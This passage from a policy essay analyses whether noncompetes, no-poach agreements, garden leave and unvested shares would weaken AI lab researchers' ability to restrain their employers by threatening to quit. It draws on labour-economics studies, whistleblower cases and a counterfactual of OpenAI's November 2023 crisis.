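Effects of 2% to 6% on pay could matter even beside the large sums that laboratories offer, because a researcher's threat to quit is credible only if their gain from leaving (E in the exit-voice game) is above zero. Suppose 100 researchers disagree with a decision and their values of E are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so that 50 of them would leave if the company ignored them. A restriction that lowers everyone's E by 0.1 reduces that number to 40, so a fifth of those who had a credible threat lose it, although nobody is much worse off.

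### How a chance to complain affects quitting

Hirschman thought that people who can object have less need to leave. In *Expectations, Wage Hikes and Worker Voice* (2022), Adhvaryu, Molina and Nyshadham tested this at Shahi Exports, India's largest exporter of ready-made clothes, after a disappointing pay rise. The rise was worth roughly $6 a month, about a third of what workers had expected.

The trial covered 1,871 workers in 12 factories. Soon after the pay rise, interviewers invited a random half of them to a confidential survey about their wages, supervisors and working conditions, and explained that the company wanted to know how satisfied they were. Over half of those who answered were somewhat or extremely dissatisfied with their wages. In the following months, the invited workers were 20% less likely to quit than the others. The effect was strongest among the workers most disappointed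 by the pay rise, and absences followed a similar pattern.

The workers who got the survey were chosen at random, so the survey very likely caused the difference. Adhvaryu and colleagues thought workers may have stayed because they hoped the company would act on their answers, or because they felt better for having been asked.

This result counts against the hope that giving staff more voice will restrain a company. The trial itself gave workers only a set of questions. Being heard makes staying more attractive, so it can end a threat to leave, as Google's pay rises may have done with DeepMind's founders in 2017, and a questionnaire costs much less. Executives who hold frequent meetings about safety but change nothing could end up with calmer staff and more freedom to act as they choose.

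But a worker who stays can object again, which is why Hirschman valued loyalty. The trial can't show which effect is larger, because it measured what the workers did, not whether the company treated them better.

On average, the company's workers earned about $104 a month and thought their best alternative job would pay about $152, yet only 18% of them quit within five months. They may have been too optimistic about other jobs, or had reasons besides pay to stay. A large gap between someone's pay and her outside offers is therefore an unreliable sign that she is about to leave, and this may also be true of researchers with offers from Meta.

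#### A channel that hardly anyone used

A later trial at the same company gave workers a permanent way to complain. In *Sotto Voce*, Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues (2021) studied about 7,000 workers in two factories near Delhi, where anyone could send an anonymous text message to the personnel department. They trained a random half of the workers to use the system and sent them reminders. Messages ranged from complaints about canteen food to reports of sexual harassment.

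Only about 5% of the trained workers used it, and almost none of the others did. Even so, the trained workers were about 10% less likely to quit and 5% less likely to be absent. About 16% of the untrained workers quit during the trial, so the training would have kept roughly 16 more people in every 1,000. The result for quitting is statistically weak. If the training had no effect, a difference that large would appear by chance between 5% and 10% of the time.

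The most likely explanation is that people valued knowing they could complain. If so, the number of reports is a poor measure of how much an anonymous channel matters. California's SB 53 requires large laboratories to set up such a channel. If their boards hear of only two or three reports a year, that could mean that staff don't care about the channel, that they don't trust it, or that they value having it even though they rarely use it. In the trial, workers who had received the training, which stressed that messages were anonymous, trusted the system more than workers who had only heard of it.

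Formal representation seems to do less to retain employees. *Sotto Voce* notes that studies of worker committees typically find no significant effect on how many people quit, and a study of Finnish companies found none from putting workers' representatives on boards. The Brookings commentary expressed the hope that works councils and board seats would turn researchers' scarcity into lasting influence. The Finnish result doesn't refute this, because a representative might change a board's decisions without changing how many employees resign.

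#### Unions and airlines

Unions are the best-known form of collective voice. Richard Freeman (1980), in *The Exit-Voice Tradeoff in the Labor Market*, found that American union members quit less often than comparable non-union workers, even after accounting for pay. This is what Hirschman's theory predicts. But workers were not randomly assigned to unions, and people who expect to stay in a job for twenty years have more reason to want one. For this kind of reason, Adhvaryu and colleagues class Freeman's study as an indirect test.

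In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2017), Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman examined Twitter complaints to large American airlines. Passengers complained more when flights ran late, especially in cities where the airline operated a large share of the flights. The airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from those cities.

Gans and colleagues explained this result by what the airline stands to lose. A customer in a city that an airline dominates is worth more to it, so it has more reason to keep her happy, even though she has fewer alternatives. In the terms of the exit-voice game, her E is lower but the airline's L is higher. The result therefore need not contradict the view that objections work only when people can leave. A researcher at the only laboratory with a particular technology might be in the same position, because she would have fewer places to take her skills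 but the laboratory would lose more if she left.

A tweet takes a minute, however, and a reply costs an airline very little. The study doesn't show that the flights became more punctual.

### Misconduct and whistleblowing

In *Unlocking Clients* (2021), Umit Gurun, Noah Stoffman and Scott Yonker studied how job mobility affects financial advisers' conduct. Since 2004, many American brokerages have joined an agreement not to sue advisers who move to another member firm and take their clients' contact details, which makes it easier for advisers to leave with their clients. They found that after firms joined, advisers moved more often, and fees and misconduct rose.

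Clients did not benefit when advisers could leave more easily, which suggests that easier exit does not always discipline employers. In this industry the adviser is often the one who misbehaves, and a firm will hesitate to punish someone who could take a hundred clients to a competitor. A high L protects anyone who has it, including people who misbehave. At an AI laboratory, an engineer who skips a safety check may be just as hard to replace as the colleague who reports him, and executives who are afraid of losing both may do nothing. The comparison is imperfect because brokerages chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed from the rest. The study is still a useful warning because it is the only one of these that follows what happens to outsiders when skilled staff become freer to leave.

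No published study appears to have measured whether noncompetes discourage whistleblowing. Balan (2021), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission writing in a personal capacity, argued that noncompetes may make it harder for workers to escape exploitative or abusive employers, and that conventional economic research doesn't measure this harm. The argument is plausible because a worker who can't take another job in her field has more to fear from being fired, and so more reason to keep quiet.

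Economists could use the 73 changes in state law that Johnson and colleagues collected to check whether employees made fewer complaints to regulators after noncompetes became easier to enforce. A drop in complaints would be hard to interpret, because workers might be frightened or employers might be behaving better. Counting accidents or proven frauds as well would help, since fear should reduce complaints but not accidents.

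#### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed at least six of the 30 whistleblowers, and four of the 30 received death threats. Blowing the whistle damaged the careers of between 43% and 57% and helped the careers of between 17% and 30%. The ranges allow for cases with missing information.

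At least 77% of the 30 whistleblowers made their first report while they still worked for the organisation. Half went first to someone inside it, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside. They seem to have turned to outsiders when internal reports failed, which suggests that many employers ignored the objection while they still had a chance to keep the whistleblower.

Beri and Baker judged that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. They tried to allow for whistleblowers' tendency to describe themselves as selfless. At least 43% had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on what they reported.

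An AI researcher can't use these percentages to estimate how likely she is to suffer for speaking up. The lists include only people who became famous and whose reports had some effect. They omit people whose managers quietly sidelined them after one complaint, as well as people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. Selecting for fame could therefore make retaliation look more or less common than it is. The lists also lack a comparison group of colleagues who knew the same facts and said nothing.

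Beri and Baker expected whistleblowing to be especially risky in AI, because people at the leading companies would risk lucrative careers in a small industry where everyone knows everyone. This fits the fear of informal punishment that former OpenAI staff have described. But the median organisation in the sample had more than 38,000 employees, and most organisations of that size could easily replace a mid-level manager. A researcher whom three competitors want to hire has some protection that the people in the sample lacked, as long as she wants to stay in the industry.

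### How far the findings apply to AI researchers

The studies provide much more evidence about E (what workers gain by leaving) than about L (what employers gain by keeping them). Nobody in the garment trials was indispensable, since Shahi loses and replaces workers all the time. Its managers complained about the cost of turnover, but losing one tailor would not have changed a decision about pay. The average technology worker in Hawaii was probably not indispensable either. The trials therefore can't show how an employer responds when someone it can't replace threatens to leave, which is what the argument about AI laboratories depends on.

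Fear of losing income probably explains some of the silence in the 30 whistleblower cases. It should matter less to a researcher who has already sold shares worth millions than to a garment worker who may be unable to pay next month's rent if she quits without another job.

None of these studies measures how many people stay in a job because they are waiting for shares to vest, though Gibson found that stock bonuses fell at the colluding companies. Unvested shares could do more to keep AI researchers in their jobs than any contract in the Hawaiian or Michigan data. If so, changing noncompete law would affect their mobility less than those studies suggest, because many would stay for the shares anyway. The researchers' narrow skills are a reason to expect a larger effect, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

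The largest difference is in why people want to leave. Most of the moves in these studies were probably about pay or supervisors, problems that a new job can solve, unlike the danger of an AI catastrophe. If one in fifty of the extra departures after Hawaii's ban was a matter of conscience, a company with 1,000 employees would have lost one additional person for that reason every fifteen months. The true proportion is unknown and can't be determined from the pay and employment records.

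The whistleblowers are closer to AI researchers in this respect. Many of them reported frauds or safety violations that harmed other people, and few stood to gain financially. But the whistleblower study is the weakest of these studies at separating cause from coincidence, while those with the strongest designs looked at people who mostly wanted better pay.

The mobility studies also all add up individual decisions. They can show that 11% more technology workers left their jobs each quarter, but those workers had not agreed to leave together, and their employers had no demand to meet. The OpenAI letter of 2023 worked because nearly everyone threatened to leave at once, for the same place and over the same decision. Nothing comparable happened in Hawaii or Michigan, so an estimate from either state could be far too low for a laboratory whose staff are organised and too high for one whose staff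 barely talk to each other.

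## Would limits on changing employers remove the check?

Researchers who join a competitor take their knowledge with them, so employers have a reason to stop them. Britain's Department for Business and Trade (2025) acknowledged in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* that noncompetes can make a company more willing to train its staff and share trade secrets with them.

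Other people would limit researchers' moves between employers because they want AI to advance more slowly. A researcher who changes laboratories may bring a method that only the old employer had, which helps the new one catch up. Bidding wars may add to the pressure to move fast, since a company that has paid heavily for a team will want results soon. One participant in the debate has proposed penalties for passing new knowledge from one researcher to another, along with a ban on founding new laboratories. This position seems to be unusual. Plans to slow AI more often deal with chips and training runs, and the existing limits on changing employers mostly come from companies protecting their secrets.

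Limits on changing employers could slow the race but also take away the staff's main way of restraining their employers. How much influence the staff would lose depends on the type of limit. The table gives the legal position in December 2026.

| Restriction | California | Rest of the US | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompete clause | Void | Depends on the state | Enforceable only if reasonable |
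| No-poach agreement | Generally illegal | Generally illegal | Generally illegal |
| Garden leave | Hard to enforce | Depends on the state and contract | Enforceable if reasonable |
| Loss of unvested shares | Legal | Legal | Legal |

### Noncompete clauses

Section 16600 of California's *Business and Professions Code* (2024) voids almost any contract that stops someone from working in a lawful profession or business. Section 16600.5 applies this rule regardless of where or when the employee signed, and lets workers sue an employer that tries to enforce such a contract. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, so neither can use a noncompete to keep a researcher from joining the other.

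The rest of the country has no single rule. The Federal Trade Commission issued a national ban in 2024, but a Texas court blocked it and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025, according to *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* (El-Aswad, 2026). Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban noncompetes. Washington, Microsoft's home state, will stop enforcing them in June 2027, including those already signed. New York generally enforces reasonable ones. Florida made them easier to enforce in 2025, and its courts now presume that noncompetes of up to four years are valid for people who earn more than twice the average wage in their county, as almost any frontier researcher would.

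British courts enforce a noncompete only if the employer can show that it is reasonable, and they accept terms longer than twelve months only in exceptional cases. But the loser of a lawsuit generally pays the winner's legal costs, so an employee may comply with a clause that a court would not enforce. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's British staff had six-month noncompetes and that some senior researchers had year-long ones.

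British law on noncompetes may soon change. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, promised on October 9, 2026, to legislate on them, though the barrister Jane McCafferty (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*, noted that he gave no details. The autumn Budget added little, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*. One option in the government's 2025 working paper was to ban noncompetes only below a certain salary, which would not help AI researchers. Another was to limit them to three months at large companies and six at small ones. This would support staff influence, because people could move soonest from the companies that most need restraining.

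A noncompete directly reduces a researcher's gain from leaving, called E in the exit-voice game. Her threat to quit is credible only if E is above 0. If a rival's offer makes E 0.3 and a required year out of the field lowers it by 0.5, E falls to −0.2 and her employer can ignore her. AI research moves quickly, so much of what she knew may be out of date after a year.

Limits on changing employers also reduce what her employer would lose if she quit. Suppose it would lose 0.7 from her missing work and 0.5 from a competitor gaining her skills. Its dependence on her (L) is then 1.2, enough to make it give way over a decision worth 1. If she can't join the competitor for a year, L may fall to about 0.7, and the employer would let her go rather than give way, even if she were certain to leave.

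Objecting becomes riskier too, because a manager who dismisses a researcher also keeps her from working in her field. Virginia has partly addressed this by barring employers, since July 2026, from enforcing a noncompete against someone they discharged without severance pay, as El-Aswad's survey of state laws notes.

In Granovetter's threshold model, a person's threshold is the number of others who must join a protest before they do. A noncompete raises researchers' thresholds, whereas a guaranteed job lowers them. Suppose ten researchers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, so that all of them would join. If a noncompete makes everyone except the first wait for one more person, the thresholds become 0, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and only the first person joins.

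People have continued to leave DeepMind despite these limits. The data company Zeki, cited in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), estimated that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Former DeepMind employees also founded 112 companies in about a year, 28 of them in Britain, according to *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni* (Chandler, 2026). These figures suggest that a delay of six or twelve months is very different from a ban on leaving. They don't show that British noncompetes have no effect, because they include people who worked in California, where a noncompete would have been void.

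Founders still find the delay costly. A start-up that has to wait a year for its first five engineers may run out of money before they arrive. Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter in September 2026 asking for an end to noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Twenty founders signed it, according to the Ukrainian news report *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи* (Сизов, 2026).

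### No-poach agreements

Employers make no-poach agreements among themselves, so a researcher may never learn of one. Competition law generally prohibits such agreements unless they are a limited part of a genuine joint project. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, applies competition law to recruitment and pay as well as prices.

If every laboratory joined a no-poach agreement, a researcher's E could fall below 0 without anyone changing her contract. Objecting would also become riskier, since she would have nowhere comparable to go if her manager turned against her. But a no-poach agreement binds only the companies that made it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could make one and still lose people to Meta, or to a company that didn't exist at the time. For a group that wants to found a rival, a no-poach agreement is therefore much less restrictive than a noncompete.

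Legal protection for cooperation on safety could unintentionally make no-poach agreements easier. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, has argued that fear of antitrust enforcement discourages laboratories from working together on safety, and another Lawfare article said policymakers could protect such cooperation more clearly. That seems sensible, but if lawmakers exempted any agreement meant to slow the AI race, laboratories could argue that a promise not to hire each other's researchers qualified because it slows the spread of methods. An exemption would have to explicitly exclude agreements on hiring and pay.

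### Garden leave

Someone on garden leave is still an employee. British courts will usually enforce the leave if the contract provides for it and the period is reasonable. In California an employer can pay an employee to do nothing, but section 16600 makes it doubtful that the employer could stop her from resigning at once and starting elsewhere.

A ban on noncompetes might therefore change little in Britain. Ward-Brennan (2026) writes in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* that lawyers in London have already prepared alternatives and that employers will use more garden leave. An earlier British government proposed a three-month cap on noncompetes in 2023 but never enacted it. The law firm Macfarlanes pointed out that the cap would not have limited garden leave. The current AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that the government will also look at long notice periods.

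Garden leave weakens a researcher's outside option less than an unpaid noncompete does. If her shares continue to vest while she waits, she may even welcome it. However, she still owes her employer an employee's loyalty, so she may not be free to criticise the company in public. A researcher who resigns over an unsafe release in January and is put on a year's garden leave might not be able to explain why she left until the following January, by which time the company could have released two more models.

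*Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that some DeepMind staff have protested against a lifelong nondisparagement clause that they fear could silence warnings about AI. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, but that would not help the staff who protested.

Garden leave becomes expensive for the employer when many people leave together. A laboratory can easily afford to pay one researcher $1 million to stay at home for a year. If 700 researchers resigned on the same day, it would have to pay $700 million for no work or let them join competitors. A mass threat to leave could therefore put more pressure on a laboratory under garden leave than under an unpaid noncompete, if the staff could organise it.

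### Loss of unvested shares

Employers in all three places can make people who resign give up unvested shares. From January 2027, new employment contracts in California cannot require a worker to pay a debt, penalty or fee because her job has ended, according to the legal website Vaquill. This probably doesn't affect ordinary vesting, because a worker who doesn't receive shares isn't paying a fee.

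Unvested shares make quitting less attractive unless a new employer compensates researchers for losing them, and few employers besides Microsoft could have done that for OpenAI's whole team in 2023. Unvested shares therefore restrict groups more than famous individuals, and push both towards the richest laboratories. Founders are a partial exception, because people may accept shares in a new company in place of the ones they give up.

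Shares also raise the cost of objecting, because someone whose manager dismisses her loses the unvested ones just as if she had resigned.

The Department for Business and Trade expected some employers to respond to a ban on noncompetes by taking deferred pay away from people who join a competitor. Unlike ordinary vesting, this would let a researcher who became a teacher keep the money. It would weaken researchers' threat to join a rival, much as a noncompete does, but not their threat to leave the field. In California, it might also be void for the same reason a noncompete is.

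### November 2023 with a one-year bar on joining Microsoft

Suppose an enforceable rule had barred everyone at OpenAI from working for Microsoft for a year after leaving. California would have voided a contract with this rule, so it would have required a federal law.

Limits on changing employers would not have changed what happened on Friday. The board would still have dismissed Altman, and Brockman and the three senior researchers would still have resigned, since they did so that day without waiting for an offer from Microsoft. Investors would still have wanted Altman back, and Thrive could still have threatened not to buy the employees' shares. The weekend talks with Altman would probably have happened too.

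The plan would have failed on Sunday night, because Nadella could not have announced that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft unless the rule exempted people whom a board had dismissed. On Monday the staff could not have written in their letter that Microsoft had positions for everyone. They would have had to threaten to leave for Google, Anthropic, Salesforce or dozens of start-ups, and they would have scattered, which Murati was already worried about.

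Staff could still have signed a letter, and their worries about the share sale and OpenAI's collapse didn't depend on Microsoft. Rosie Campbell might not have signed, because she did so out of fear that OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft. Others might have hesitated because the threat would have looked more like a bluff, or because the board could have tested it by refusing their demands.

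Whether the board would have given way depends on how much each director thought OpenAI needed its staff. An employer should give way when the probability that staff will leave, multiplied by the loss if they do (L), is greater than its gain from the disputed decision, which is set at 1 here. Suppose the directors thought a mass departure was 40% likely with Microsoft's offer and 15% likely without it. A director who put L at 3 would have yielded with the offer (0.4 × 3 = 1.2) but not without it (0.15 × 3 = 0.45). Sutskever, who thought OpenAI would be destroyed, might have put L at 10 and yielded either way (4 with the offer, 1.5 without).

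The rule would also have strengthened Toner's argument that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. If the staff had scattered instead of building the same systems at Microsoft, research on the most advanced models might have slowed.

Microsoft could have got around the rule fairly easily. Altman could have founded an independent company with Microsoft's money and computing power, and the staff could have joined it. Or Microsoft could have promised them jobs a year later and paid them to wait. Paying 770 people $500,000 each would have cost about $385 million, less than 2% of the $25 billion Microsoft expected to spend on absorbing the team. Only a rule that covered all competitors, new companies and payments for waiting would have prevented this.

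Under the narrow rule, Altman might still have returned, but probably later and after making more concessions. Under the broad rule, the staff could only have threatened to leave AI research or to stop working properly, and the directors would have had time to explain themselves and look for new managers.

### Do restrictions leave any check in place?

Broad restrictions would arguably remove the check, because a broad noncompete makes a threat to leave less believable and less damaging to the employer. AI researchers are especially exposed to such restrictions because their skills are narrow. Staff who can't found a new laboratory also can't give later objectors a place to work. Executives who no longer fear departures would have less reason to grant staff a board seat or a safety committee.

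Even an unenforceable clause can have some of these effects. EIG, an American think tank, described companies that wouldn't hire a junior worker even though they knew her noncompete was probably unenforceable. A new employer would pay a famous researcher's legal costs, but it might not hire an engineer two years out of university.

Restrictions can't stop people from leaving the field altogether, as Coxon did. Suppose a researcher would gain 0.6 from no longer taking part in something she thinks is wrong, and lose 0.5 in pay by becoming a teacher. Her E is 0.1 with or without a noncompete, so her threat to quit remains credible. A noncompete might even make it more convincing, because nobody could suspect her of seeking a rival's offer that she couldn't accept.

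But probably few researchers would give up AI research to leave a laboratory. If 100 researchers would leave over a decision and only ten of them would give up AI research to do it, a noncompete prevents 90 of the resignations. The ten who would still leave care most about safety, but ten resignations may not be enough to stop the release of an important model. A laboratory could also try to avoid hiring such people.

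#### Staff who can't leave may object more

Hirschman's account of the Nigerian railway suggests another reply, that critics who can't leave will complain more loudly. DeepMind fits this well. Its British staff seem to face the tightest limits on changing employers at any frontier laboratory, and they were the first to vote to unionise. They have also protested against the lifelong ban on criticism. But Google's military contracts gave them a reason to organise that was unrelated to noncompetes, and many of their colleagues have left despite the limits.

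Restrictions might also help by making employers more willing to share information. The Conversable Economist (2025), an economics blog, noted in explaining the case for noncompetes that an employer may limit important information to a few employees if they can easily leave. A laboratory with noncompetes might share its test results more widely, so more people would notice a problem and be able to object, even though each of them would have less power to do anything about it.

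This would help mainly with problems that executives don't know about. If they understand the objection and still want to go ahead, staff need some way to put pressure on them, and it is not yet clear how much pressure DeepMind's union can put on Google. East Germany also suggests that people who can't leave may not object much, since its citizens mostly kept quiet until Hungary opened the border.

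#### Threats over pay, and threats against a board

Many threats to quit have nothing to do with safety. Researchers use outside offers to get raises, and OpenAI's staff used one to defeat directors whose job was to restrain the company. Limits on changing employers would weaken these threats along with threats made over safety, so the limits would reduce safety less than they would reduce staff influence.

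But restricting everyone for this reason would be a mistake. In most disputes over a release or a contract, executives want to go ahead, and a noncompete would strengthen them every time while only occasionally strengthening an independent board. A narrower rule could bar a large investor from offering jobs to a company's entire staff while the company's board is deciding who should run it. That rule would have blocked Microsoft's offer in 2023 but still let researchers take jobs they had found themselves.

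#### What a rival gains

When John Jumper moved to Anthropic, two other researchers who had worked on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, followed him. People who want to slow AI down rightly point out that the world may be no safer if a researcher leaves one laboratory in protest and speeds up another.

The spread of knowledge to competitors is also part of what gives the threat its force. In the example where the employer stood to lose 0.7 in work and 0.5 to a competitor, the 0.7 alone would not have made it give way. A restriction that keeps knowledge from spreading will therefore usually make employers less afraid of losing the people who have it. Someone who thinks the spread of methods is the greater danger could reasonably accept such a restriction, but should count the researchers' lost influence against it.

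A laboratory can also slow the spread of methods without restricting where its staff work next. In 2025 DeepMind reportedly introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers. The embargo leaves researchers free to quit, although Zeki thought the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to them.

### Restrictions that would leave staff some influence

A government that restricted moves could make an exception for people who resign over safety, but someone would have to decide why each researcher had left. Her employer could hardly be trusted to do it, and a court might take most of a year to rule, by which time a one-year bar would be nearly over. A small independent panel could decide within two weeks, but its members would need access to confidential test results.

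An employee with a better offer could abuse the exception by claiming a safety concern on the day she resigned. To prevent this, the panel could require her to have raised the concern in writing before she received the offer. If she wrote to her manager about a failed test in March, got an offer in May and resigned in June, the dates would show that her concern came first. This would also encourage people to object before leaving, which gives the employer a chance to fix the problem. But cautious employees might start filing concerns every month in case they later wanted to leave, and managers would stop reading them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave in future, might not have qualified.

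Requiring employers to pay people during a noncompete avoids the question of motive. France, Germany and Italy already require this. Britain considered a similar rule in 2020, according to the law firm Blake Morgan, but the government proposed the three-month cap instead. The pay would have to include the shares that would have vested, because salary is often the smaller part of what a researcher earns. With full pay, researchers could afford to leave, and a mass walkout would be very expensive for the employer.

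Rich laboratories could abuse this by paying a few important critics to do nothing for a year, which they might consider cheap. Some employees might also resign for the paid holiday. A three-month limit would reduce both problems. An employer that wanted to keep someone away from a rival for longer would have to persuade her to stay.

Protected disclosure would let a departing researcher explain her reasons to a regulator, and in some cases to the public, whatever her contract said. A regulator or court would judge whether the disclosure qualified for protection, but not whether it gave her real reason for leaving. A researcher might use a disclosure to pass secrets to her next employer, so public statements would need tighter limits than confidential reports. Employers could abuse those limits by labelling embarrassing facts trade secrets. Protected disclosure wouldn't help researchers who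 can't afford a year without work, but those who did quit could still do the company some harm by explaining why.

Elected staff representatives depend least on anyone's ability to leave, and nobody would have to judge a resignation. With a seat on the board, or a right to see safety results before a release, they could object even if every researcher had a noncompete. They would need protection from dismissal and some power to delay a decision, or executives could hear their objections and proceed anyway.

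The staff might elect someone who wanted faster releases and a higher share price. In November 2023 they would very likely have elected a supporter of Altman. Letting representatives delay a release, but not remove a director or approve a release that the board had refused, would limit this risk. Management could still campaign for friendly candidates, and a secret ballot would only partly prevent that.

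Full pay during a short bar on changing employers, combined with protected disclosure, seems the most practical of these arrangements because neither requires anyone to prove why she left. Representatives would matter more as AI systems took over research and each departure hurt a laboratory less. Staff would have to win these protections before a restriction took effect, because they would have much less bargaining power afterwards.
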